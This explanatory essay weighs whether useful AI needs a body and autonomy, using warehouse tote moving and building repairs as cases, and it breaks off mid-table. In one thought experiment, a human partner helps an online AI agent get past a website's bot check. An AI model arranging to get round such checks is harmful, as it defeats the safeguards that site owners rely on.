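# Does useful AI need a body and autonomy, and what would a humanoid robot with human-level cognition cost?

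## What is being compared, and how a humanoid robot works

A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach, with two arms, a torso and usually two legs. Ichiro Kato built early full-sized examples in Japan, including WABOT-1, and Honda's P2 later became the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk using an onboard computer. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala et al., 2026) dates the current commercial boom to 2022. The companies involved are targeting factories and warehouses, which earlier researchers had thought unsuitable for legged robots.

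Humanoid robots with human-level cognition appeal partly because software can already write programs, draft reports and work through technical problems that used to need a trained person. A company or government that buys such work may reasonably ask what it would take to get the same competence in physical work. Human-level cognition here means planning, learning and solving problems as well as an ordinary competent adult would in the same job. Whether a humanoid with that ability is a sensible answer depends on the job, even if it looks like the obvious one, and two jobs mark the ends of the range.

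### Totes and repairs

The narrow job is moving totes, the plastic bins in which warehouses carry goods. At a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, the logistics company GXO uses a humanoid called Digit to lift totes off mobile robots and place them on conveyors, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility, which makes Digit, also supplies the fleet software that coordinates each handoff. The job takes little thought because the totes and the route are familiar, but the robot must repeat the same lift, carry and release for hours and stop promptly when something gets in the way.

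GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the site, which is good evidence that a humanoid can do the job but weak evidence that it does it well. KultureGeek's *Digit*, a French report, notes that GXO plans to use the robot at two more warehouses, but that Agility has not given the number of robots or the expected productivity gains there. GXO has also signed with a second maker, Apptronik, and aims to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

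The broad job is repairing things in unfamiliar buildings. Suppose a tenant reports a cold radiator. The repairer has to find the radiator and perhaps the boiler, ask when the trouble began, guess the cause and test that guess. The repairer may then have to reach behind furniture, or free a seized valve without cracking the pipe. If the guess was wrong, the repairer has to notice and start again. The next building will have a different layout and fittings.

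Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes that carmakers needed enormous amounts of data to automate driving, and that homes and construction sites vary far more than highways do. Engineers therefore tend to put robots in well-defined spaces and give them one job. The article, written in late 2025, describes humanoids as still far from being general household helpers.

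### The parts of the machine

A humanoid runs a continuous loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, computers turn the measurements into commands, motors carry out the commands, and the sensors measure the result.

The robot estimates its own posture using encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial unit, which measures how the body is rotating and accelerating. Cameras and lidar, a laser range-finder, measure the surroundings. Hands need their own sensors because a hand often hides the object it is holding. The American company Figure, in *Introducing Helix 02*, describes a humanoid with cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Touch-sensitive skin for the whole body is less mature. Frey and colleagues cite its poor durability and the difficulty of fitting it.

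The measurements then go to at least two kinds of neural network. The upper one is a slow reasoning model, usually a vision-language model trained on images and text, which takes in the instruction and the camera images and produces the next goal. The lower one is a faster vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix* explains why both are used: vision-language models are "general, but not fast", while networks trained for movement are "fast but not general". (Figure calls the two together a VLA, but other developers often use the name only for the faster network.) The slow model also has to stay involved after the task begins. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that VLA models alone do not consistently track progress through a long task, change the plan or recover from failure.

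Fast controllers turn the movement targets into forces. In Figure's design the VLA layer sends joint targets 200 times a second to a whole-body controller, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. At the bottom, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes, a servo compares each joint's target with its measured position and computes a torque, or turning force. A common rule is

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

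where q is the joint's measured angle, q̇ is its speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed numbers that set stiffness and damping. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes. The damping term slows the joint so that it does not overshoot.

An actuator, or powered joint, delivers that torque using a motor, gearing, a sensor and drive electronics. Ordinary electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so engineers once used high gear ratios to multiply it. High gearing adds friction and makes the joint hard to turn from outside, so the foot cannot give way and takes the full shock of each step. Newer legged robots use wide, flat motors with low gearing. Frey and colleagues explain that torque in such a joint is nearly proportional to the motor current, so the controller can regulate force through the current, without a separate force sensor.

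A battery powers the motors, sensors and onboard computers. A legged robot uses power even when standing still, because its motors have to hold the body up. Some makers design their robots to avoid long stops for recharging. UBTECH's Walker S2, for example, can swap its own battery, according to Scientific American.

### One instruction, from words to motor current

A worker points at a tote and tells the robot, "put that bin on the belt." Microphones and cameras record the words and the gesture. The slow model has to work out which bin and which belt the worker means. It then breaks the request into goals: walk to the tote, grip it, carry it, set it down, let go.

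Robots differ in how the slow model passes a goal down to the faster layers. In Figure's system, it sends a latent, a list of numbers whose meaning the faster network has learned. The system in *HODAgent* (2026), which runs on the Unitree G1 humanoid, uses explicit movement commands, such as a distance to walk or an angle to turn. A motion planner then prepares the command for the whole-body controller. Explicit commands are easier for an engineer to inspect, but they may limit the robot. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the team behind the LeVERB system argues that fixed commands confine humanoids to slow tasks in which balance hardly changes.

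Suppose the goal is now "grip the tote". The VLA model converts new camera images into targets for the arms, hands, waist and legs, and revises those targets as the hands close in. When the arms take the load, the robot's centre of mass moves forward. Unlike a robot arm bolted to a bench, a humanoid then has to lean back or shift its feet, and a step changes where its hands can reach. The whole-body controller makes the correction within milliseconds, the servos convert it into torques, and the drive electronics send current to the motors. Once the tote is on the belt, the slow model checks the new images and either ends the task or plans again.

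Different levels of control handle different unexpected problems. The balance controller handles a tote that is heavier than expected. If the belt is full, the slow model must decide whether to wait or put the tote somewhere else. A tote leaking an unknown liquid may require a person. The slow model has little to do in a warehouse, where fleet software can issue the order and track the tote, but it would be working for most of the visit in the repair job.

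### Moravec's paradox

The slow model at the top does what people regard as the clever part, but the work below it has been harder to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew attention to this reversal, now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that by 1965 computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to such machines. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could reliably find and move ordinary chess pieces was still out of reach.

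Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so they overrate its difficulty. They overlook the skill needed to grasp a cup because everyone has it. Moravec offered this explanation with hindsight, and it leaves open what machines lack. He thought they largely lacked computing power, and estimated that the computers of his day were a million times less capable than people at perception and movement.

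Some economists still build on that view. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as automating an hour of mental work. If computing capacity grows about 22% a year, machines take over the mental work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The long delay comes almost entirely from the assumed ratio, which Bara calls a rough estimate.

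Current controllers give some reason to doubt a ratio that large. Figure's balance controller has ten million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. At roughly two operations per parameter and 1,000 runs a second, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Bara's estimate for handling objects or navigating starts at 10¹⁵. The comparison is not conclusive, because balance is only part of physical skill and vision takes much larger networks, but it suggests that a trained network can perform a physical skill with little computation. Learning the skill may be harder. Language models learned from vast amounts of text, and no comparable record exists of the forces and exact motions in everyday manual work. Video does not easily fill the gap, because pictures of people doing things do not give their detailed motions, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg told an interviewer quoted in Scientific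 American.

### The gap in late 2026

A single AI model now shows both sides of the paradox. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model without robot-specific fine-tuning for the test, choose every movement target for a simulated two-armed robot. Over 2,100 trials of 42 tabletop tasks it succeeded 22.48% of the time, which put it ahead of all 40 robot-trained systems on the public leaderboard. (Astra received written task descriptions that the other systems had not been given, so the ranking is not quite like for like.)

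The average doesn't show how much the results varied by task. In arranging numbers to make the largest value, Astra succeeded in 60% of trials and the best robot-trained system in 4.7%. In a tile game, Astra could pick out the correct tile but completed none of its trials, while the best robot-trained system completed 90%. Astra also failed every trial at inserting tubes into a rack.

Part of the shortfall came from how Astra had to give its commands. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had the same model write short programs that combined basic movements, checked the outcome and tried again. Its success rate on the same simulated benchmark rose to 51.6%. The model's skill at programming, a mental task, made up for some of its physical clumsiness.

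Real hardware is harder to control. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on a physical two-armed robot, using six tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. Each trial allowed 40 actions. The strongest models averaged scores of 45% to 48%, mostly for partial progress, and they rarely finished a task. Even the fastest took over a minute for each completed step. Allowing more actions would help. The paper cites another team's tests in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, though the runs took tens of minutes. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their hardware trials after Astra's commands damaged equipment.

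Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. The score cannot pass 100%, so it had room for only about one more doubling after October, and the trend does not show how soon a robot could work a full shift without mistakes. These arms also stood on a fixed base and did not have to walk or balance. Figure's humanoid has gone further in one respect, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence that the company describes as fully autonomous. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* cautions that Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the film took.

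### Three separate questions

A humanoid with human-level cognition bundles together three things that a buyer can choose separately: a body, autonomy and human shape.

Embodiment means having a physical body whose sensors and motors connect the AI to the world. Lifting a tote takes a person or a machine. Finding out why a radiator is cold may take only a video call and good questions, although the repair still needs hands. Apart from what particular tasks require, some researchers argue that an AI needs a body to understand the world at all.

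Autonomy is the ability to carry on with a task and handle surprises without a person directing each step. It does not depend on having a body. A program that writes and tests other programs overnight has a good deal of autonomy, while a robot under teleoperation, where a person controls it from a distance, has very little.

The main argument for a human shape is that people designed buildings and tools to suit themselves, so a robot of similar build can in theory use aisles, stairs, door handles and tools without alterations. But a robot can have arms without having legs. Two legs can climb stairs and step over obstacles, and they take up little floor space, but the robot has to keep balancing or it falls. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to roll on wheels because legs used too much power. That still looks like a strong objection to legs for a robot moving totes on a level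 warehouse floor, but it is weaker for a repair robot that has to reach a third-floor flat without a lift.

Several other routes could get the totes moved or the radiator working:

- A person can do the whole job, as now.
- Software without a body can diagnose the fault, order the part and book the visit.
- Software can guide a less experienced worker through the repair by phone or headset.
- A special-purpose machine, designed for one kind of task, can transfer totes without hands or legs.
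- A wheeled robot with arms can handle varied objects wherever the floor is level.
- A teleoperated robot can put a distant person's judgement on the site.
- The owner can change the site itself, for example by extending the conveyor so that nobody has to carry the totes.

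## Deciding whether the work needs a body

Several ways of getting a radiator fixed use no robot for at least part of the job. Whether software could do its part as well as a good repairer depends on whether an intelligent machine must have a body, which AI researchers have long disputed. The claim that it must is called the embodiment thesis, and people mean different things by it. It can mean that an AI needs a body to acquire intelligence, to use intelligence each time it works on a problem, or only to do physical work, since software cannot lift a tote.

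The difference matters to a buyer. If an AI needs a body to become intelligent, even a company that only wants software written depends on someone having built robots to train the AI. If an AI needs a body to think, the company must keep paying for robots for as long as it uses the system. If a body only helps with lifting, turning and carrying, the buyer can do without one for any part of a job that involves no such work.

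Researchers also disagree about what counts as a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) also allows virtual environments, so a simulated robot can qualify. *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) uses a much broader definition that includes an intelligent network router, because it senses traffic, learns from it and manages it. The claim that AI needs a body is easy to defend under that definition, but it then gives no reason to buy a robot. The narrow sense, a physical body with sensors and motors, is the relevant one for estimating cost.

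### Acquiring intelligence

Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine with or without a body in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report first published in 1970. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes Turing's idea for a robot. Its builders would replace each part of a man with a machine, using television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motorised handling gear. A computer would control it from a distance, because computers of the time would have been immense. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, and suggested starting with games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

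Turing objected to bodies on engineering grounds and did not claim that they contribute nothing. His list has been a good guide to what machines could do without them. For example, programs now far surpass people at chess and Go. One likely reason is that a chess player or a mathematician can receive the whole problem and return the answer in symbols.

Brooks has spent his career on the approach Turing rejected. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators to ground its representations in the physical world. He argued partly from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert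 knowledge are fairly simple once an animal can sense a changing world and move around in it. Moravec argued similarly, but Brooks went further, concluding that researchers should build the physical skill first.

Brooks anticipated the obvious objection that symbols were perhaps the key invention, since progress sped up once evolution had produced them, and that researchers can start from there. He answered that mobile robots designed around symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair point about robots, but it does not apply to programs that never have to match a symbol to a sensor reading. Brooks also said that evidence should decide whether his hypothesis is true, and the evidence since then suggests that reasoning can develop before physical skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed at the tile game even though it knew the right tile.

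Supporters of embodiment also cite a kitten experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. As Paolo and colleagues describe it, one kitten could move and control a carousel while a second could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally.

But both kittens had bodies, and the passive one lacked control over what it saw. The result therefore supports learning by acting, but it cannot show whether the action has to be physical. It also concerns how sight develops in a young animal, so applying it to algebra or fault-finding requires a further argument. Paolo and colleagues add that every known form of intelligence has a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that this does not show that every possible form must have one.

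Programs without bodies can also learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and changes its behaviour to score better. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that used trial and error to master Go and to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing. More recent evidence comes from Astra, a general-purpose model that was already skilled at programming when Si and colleagues used it in their robot tests.

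An AI therefore probably doesn't need a body to become good at mathematics or programming. Those fields have an advantage over repair work because a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Checking a repair may mean waiting for the heating to come on, and a bad attempt can flood the flat.

The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes an intermediate possibility, in which an AI needs a body once to learn about things like distance and cause and effect, then passes on what it learned to systems without bodies. If so, bodies would be a development cost. A developer could train a system on a fleet of robots, then spread the cost of the fleet over the copies it sells for desk work.

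Language models may fit a looser version of this idea. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up second-hand some of what those people discovered by handling things. Kelly favours AIs that keep their bodies. He doubts that a disembodied human mind would stay sane for long, but people may depend on their senses in ways that a program does not. A better reason to keep some sensors is that the world changes, and a system trained on old boilers will eventually be used on a new one. Kelly also notes that the body could be a vehicle, a building or a large network of small devices instead of a humanoid. A block of flats with a temperature sensor in every room would nearly qualify.

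### Where symbols get their meaning

A system could use words skilfully without access to what they refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, when people normally supply the meaning by reading its output. He compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more words the learner does not understand.

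Harnad's proposed solution was to tie the names of categories to sensory representations, so that a system's use of a word would depend partly on how the thing it names looks or sounds. This requires senses but not obviously arms or legs, since a fixed camera can supply images.

Ma and Narayanan define grounding more broadly. They say symbols gain meaning when they have consistent, causal links to things in a reality outside the symbols, and that reality can be digital. When a programming system reports that a test has failed, the report refers to an event inside a computer, and the system can run the test again to check. But software has to rely on a photograph, a sensor or a person's account to connect the words "the valve has seized" to a valve in somebody's flat.

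Tan and Jaiswal argue that descriptions in words lose too much, because a sentence is only one interpretation of what happened. Saying that pork belly can be eaten, for example, leaves out cooking, allergies and religious rules. They also argue that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.

The banana example shows that somebody needed a body to gain the knowledge, but not that everyone who uses it needs the same experience. People can learn from a book that a mushroom is poisonous without eating one. Lost detail is a more serious problem for the repair job. A tenant who types "the valve is stuck" has not said how hard they tried to turn it, or in which direction. Software can ask for these details, but it must first identify them as relevant.

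Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether text alone can ground meaning. Ma and Narayanan cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that no system can derive real-world meaning by manipulating text that is meaningless to it. Against this, Ma and Narayanan cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form internal representations of space and time. A buyer can test the software without settling this debate. It can diagnose faults in several hundred unfamiliar buildings, and the buyer can then check whether its diagnoses are accurate enough for the job by comparing them with what repairers find.

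### Is grounding enough?

Ma and Narayanan go on to argue that an intelligent system needs grounding but not a body. Their argument has five premises:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. To have motivation, an agent must rank some states above others. Symbols alone carry no such ranking, so it must come from grounding, but the states can be digital.
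3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. Language models already predict text extremely well from its statistical patterns.
4. An agent comes to understand causes by acting and observing what changes. Its environment must follow consistent rules but need not be physical.
5. To learn from experience, an agent must be able to value outcomes and find ways to reach better ones. Grounding supplies the values, and reinforcement learning shows that programs can do the rest in digital environments.

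The first premise draws on five published definitions of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent with all four properties satisfies every one of them. If they are right, and a bodiless agent could have all four, then intelligence does not require a body. This would not show that intelligence requires grounding, because something might be intelligent without having all four. Ma and Narayanan try to rule this out by arguing that prediction alone satisfies none of the definitions and that the other three properties all depend on grounding. Anyone who rejects the definitions can still reject the claim that intelligence requires grounding.

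A more practical objection to the premises about causes and experience is that the programs that support them mostly work in games, mathematics and other areas with clear rules and a clear measure of success. Tan and Jaiswal point out that game-playing systems are narrow, and that even simple rule changes can disrupt them. Success in these areas is far from the general competence of an ordinary adult.

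In a thought experiment, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and works out which methods pay best. A human partner carries out its instructions when it needs help, for example to get past a website's bot check, but does not contribute ideas. They argue that, "if implemented optimally", the agent could handle complex tasks as capably as its partner. With that condition, they assume much of what a sceptic would question. But the example shows what kind of work they have in mind, and the agent could do nearly all of it on a computer.

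Whether an intelligent agent needs a body also depends on which environments it should be able to handle. One of the five definitions refers to achieving goals in "a wide range of environments". If the range includes kitchens and boiler rooms, an agent confined to the internet does badly however good its code is. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence means mastering one's own environment, so an online agent does not need physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave. They add that software could in theory acquire this sense from images and sound, and cite systems that learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual data. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience may be the only tractable way. This concession matters little if the agent writes software, but it supports much of the case for embodiment if the agent has to repair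 buildings.

They have a better answer to the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture the physical world. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem states that a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal without loss if it takes samples often enough:

f_s > 2 f_max

where f_s is the number of samples per second and f_max is the highest frequency in the signal. If the sound of a knocking pipe contains frequencies up to 5,000 Hz, a recorder needs slightly more than 10,000 samples a second, which an ordinary phone can manage. But the theorem applies only to signals that a sensor has picked up. Even a perfect recording of the pipe does not show whether the knocking would stop if somebody tightened a bracket. To find that out, somebody has to tighten it, which is also what the premise about causes would lead one to expect.

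### Exercising intelligence

An AI that had learned all it needed might still have to act in order to think. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes a finding about Tetris, the video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Experienced players turn a shape on the screen while working out where it should go, which is faster than only imagining it turned.

This is good evidence that people use actions to help them think. But the action takes place on a screen, and a program can turn the shapes too. A programming system does something similar when it runs a half-finished program to see what breaks. *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argues more generally that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient even for studying complete agents in real environments, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments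 in them also take less money, effort and expertise.

Brooks's own robots are a stronger case for physical action. He opposed designs in which a perception system describes the world in symbols and a separate program reasons about the description. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task. In a standard AI puzzle about a monkey trying to reach some bananas, the program receives a description of boxes, bananas and which things are above others. That description does not help if the task is to decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks thought that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should store less and look more often.

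His group's robot Herbert worked this way. It wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of the control system that located a can lined the robot up with it but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when its controllers detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert could therefore take a can from a person's hand and carry on, although nobody had programmed a routine for that.

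Herbert shows how much a machine can do with little internal description when everything relevant is within reach of its sensors. Repairers often have to find causes they can't observe directly. A radiator may be cold because of a faulty pump in the basement, and to work that out from the radiator, the repairer needs some idea of how the heating system fits together. According to Ma and Narayanan's summary, Brooks was arguing by 1991 that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models merely make it tractable. But repairers have limited time to find a fault, so tractability matters a great deal to them.

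Planning raises a similar issue. Tan and Jaiswal argue that even a high-level planner has to understand physical limits, such as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear, and that these limits would differ for a child-sized robot and a truck-sized one. This is true, but a planner without a body can use limits that somebody has measured. For example, a warehouse operator knows the weight of a full tote and the width of every aisle.

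The difficult steps depend on facts that can be learned only by touching the object. A repairer turns an old valve partly to find out whether it will turn, and judges from the resistance whether to push harder or stop, so the same movement is both test and repair. For steps like this, the embodiment thesis is right that exercising intelligence requires a body. But a knowledgeable person could do most of the earlier diagnosis over the phone.

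### Being useful in physical work

Tan and Jaiswal's most straightforward argument is about usefulness. They suggest that general-purpose robots are probably the most common reason for interest in general intelligence, and that an AI that could not act in the real world would be worth much less. Few people would dispute that a robot needs a body. But the argument has no bearing on how an AI thinks, and Tan and Jaiswal accept that AI already matches people at some intellectual tasks without a body.

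They also argue that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced that a system had general intelligence until it had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. But a system could have general intelligence before anyone was convinced of it. Their evidence against language-only systems, such as invented facts and poor results on common-sense tests, also comes from 2023 models. Still, it is sensible to demand a long trial in uncontrolled conditions before paying for a repair robot, though it would be odd to demand one of a program that writes software.

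### A test for a particular job

A buyer can largely settle whether a particular job needs a body by listing everything the worker has to find out, say, decide or change. The buyer then marks each item by whether it can go through a screen, a sensor or another person's hands. Software can handle the items that go through a screen. Sensors can supply information but cannot move anything. Items that need hands require a person or a machine on site.

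The marks for the two jobs might look like this:

| Job | Input or output | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Totes | Which tote goes to which conveyor | Screen: fleet software already has the order |
| Totes | Whether the tote is in place and the belt is clear | Sensor: a fixed camera or a light beam |
| Totes | Moving the tote onto the belt | A person or machine on the site |
| Repair | When the trouble began and what has changed since | Screen: a call with the tenant |
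| Repair | Which radiators and pipes are warm | Sensor, or the tenant's hands |
| Repair | Ordering the part and booking the visit | Screen |
| Repair | Whether the valve will turn, and how much force it can take | Hands on the valve |
| Repair | Freeing the valve or fitting a new one | Hands on the valve |

Software and sensors can handle everything in the tote job except moving the tote, which takes something physical. The list does not include legs, fingers or a face, though, and a longer conveyor might remove the last item altogether. The job therefore needs a machine, but it is little evidence that the machine must be intelligent or that its intelligence must come from having a body.

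The repair job divides more evenly between work that needs a body and work that doesn't. Suppose a repairer normally makes one visit to find the fault and another to fit the part. Good software could talk to the tenant, look at photographs, identify the likely fault and order the part, which might save the first visit but not the second. The tenant might check whether a pipe is warm, but few landlords would want a tenant to dismantle a valve. A humanoid could replace the repairer only if it could do that physical work. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that the current generation will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training.

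The list is limited by what its writer knows about the work. Ma and Narayanan mention tacit knowledge, which people gain from physical experience and cannot fully put into words. A repairer describing the job may leave out the damp smell in the hallway or the stain on the ceiling below, because noticing them takes no deliberate effort. The buyer should therefore watch several repairs as well as ask about them, and add to the list whatever the repairer reacts to.

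The buyer should also note when each piece of information is needed. A photograph of a boiler's warning light is still useful five minutes later, but the resistance of a seized valve is useful only while somebody is turning it, because the pipe may crack before a tenant can describe it over the phone. When information has to guide a movement already under way, the sensing and the movement have to happen together on site, in a repairer's hand or a robot's.

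## Deciding how much autonomy the work needs

A robot doing physical work could still take orders from a person elsewhere, so a buyer who needs a body must also decide how much autonomy it should have. The buyer has to pay people to help a robot with too little autonomy, but may have to pay for damage that a person would have prevented if the robot has too much.

### Why a robot needs any autonomy

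Some corrections have to happen before a distant person could react. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal between one of its driverless taxis and an assistance centre in the United States typically takes about 0.15 seconds each way, or about 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad. The round trip to a US centre therefore takes about 0.3 seconds, and a person needs roughly another 0.2 seconds to react, so a remote correction arrives about half a second after the trouble starts. By then, a tote that slipped out of a robot's hands would have fallen 1.2 metres and probably hit the floor.

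Balance fails almost as quickly. If a robot's centre of mass starts a small distance x₀ in front of its ankles and nothing corrects it, the distance grows roughly as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t / √(h/g))

where h is the height of the centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With the centre of mass one metre up, 3 centimetres becomes 7.5 after half a second and about 34 after a full second, well beyond the toes. In the half-second before the first remote correction arrived, Figure's balance controller would have made about 500 of its own.

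This rules out remote control of the robot's reflexes. But a person on another continent could still choose which tote the robot lifts, as long as the robot keeps its own balance and grip. Most driverless-vehicle companies divide the work similarly, with remote staff generally offering guidance and leaving the steering and braking to the vehicle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 miles an hour, a speed at which the car travels 1.3 metres during such a delay.

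A second reason for autonomy is that a robot with its own full-time operator saves no labour. At a wage of $30 an hour, supervision costs $30 for each hour the robot works, in addition to the cost of the robot. Good operators also take time to train. In their paper on *HELP*, a system for training robots, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that people often need weeks or months to learn delicate remote work, such as slowing the arm just before a test tube enters its hole.

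Full-time teleoperation can still make sense if people cannot safely enter the site or would spend much of the day travelling. A repairer who drives for four hours a day might serve more tenants from a desk. Teleoperation makes less sense in an ordinary warehouse, where the operator could walk over and pick up the tote.

Factories avoid paying for constant control by scripting every movement, but that works only if the task hardly changes. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues estimate in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (2025) that a large new car-assembly line can cost $10 million to $60 million or more and take years to build. For an unusual line in an existing factory, they put the total cost of integration at four to six times the price of the robots. A carmaker can spread that expense over years of repeating the same movements.

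Nobody can fully script the repair of a seized valve behind a tenant's sofa in advance. If a repair visit has ten points at which the repairer might find any of three things, a complete script needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths, even without allowing for the layout of the flat. The robot therefore has to work out what to do on site. Moving totes needs far less autonomy, because an engineer can script the normal case and list most of the exceptions.

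### Acting or only advising

A buyer could accept that reflexes must be autonomous and still want the slow reasoning model only to give advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, would lose out to AIs that are allowed to act. He was responding to the proposal that developers could stay safe by building tool AIs.

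Part of his argument is economic. A person who has to approve every step adds cost and delay, so a company that removes the person can undercut one that doesn't. The rest is about learning. A system that acts can choose which experiments to try and which data to collect, so it should become more capable than one that learns only from what people give it. The repair job is a good example, since the robot has to test the valve by turning it.

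The economic part of the argument is weaker when a person's check is more useful. A check is worth paying for if it is expected to prevent losses greater than its cost. Suppose a check takes two minutes, which costs $1 at a wage of $30 an hour, and the robot would otherwise be wrong once in 100 times. If a misplaced tote costs $2 to put right, the $1 check saves only two cents on average. If cutting the wrong pipe causes $2,000 of water damage, a check that reliably catches the mistake saves $20 on average. Gwern's argument is also a prediction about competition, and companies may remove worthwhile checks if somebody else, such as the tenant downstairs, pays for the mistakes.

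Margaret Mitchell and colleagues made the opposing case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that safety risks are the most serious because they can lead to deaths. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They accept that partially autonomous agents can be useful, but object to systems that can write and run their own code without human limits.

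Neither example job needs that much freedom, so a buyer can accept Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion and still use a robot that works for hours unaided. The harder disagreement is over whether limits on autonomy will last. If Gwern is right about competition, companies will face steady pressure to loosen them, and within a few years a robot that used to ask before cutting a pipe may do it without asking.

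Human involvement doesn't guarantee safety either. All seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous remote advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Limits on task, place and time

A buyer can choose something between advice and full autonomy by letting a robot act alone within stated limits. A task limit lists the actions the robot may take without asking. A repair robot might be allowed to inspect pipes, bleed a radiator and fit a listed part, but have to ask before it cuts a pipe or shuts off the water to other flats. By the calculation above, the robot should need approval for actions where mistakes are expensive and a person is likely to catch them.

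A robot can be limited to places where it has proved competent, and that limit can change, as it has for driverless taxis. In late 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in every American market, but its cars could keep driving on other streets with the same software. A warehouse could keep a robot to one marked aisle, and a landlord could restrict it to the flat and boiler room named in the work order.

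Permission for a robot to act autonomously can be limited to one shift, one visit, or as long as somebody is available to help. The robot then needs something safe to do when the permission ends or nobody answers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that remote specialists can only offer Aurora's driverless trucks information or advice. If none responds to a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A humanoid carrying a radiator up a staircase has no equally simple option.

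These limits on what the robot may do don't make the remaining work easy. A robot allowed to repair only one radiator in one flat this afternoon still has to find out why the radiator is cold.

### A scale of robot autonomy

Knuhtsen and colleagues divide robots into five levels, based on what is commercially viable as well as what is possible. They place each level on two axes, agency and dexterity.

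| Level | What the robot can do | Use in mid-2025 |
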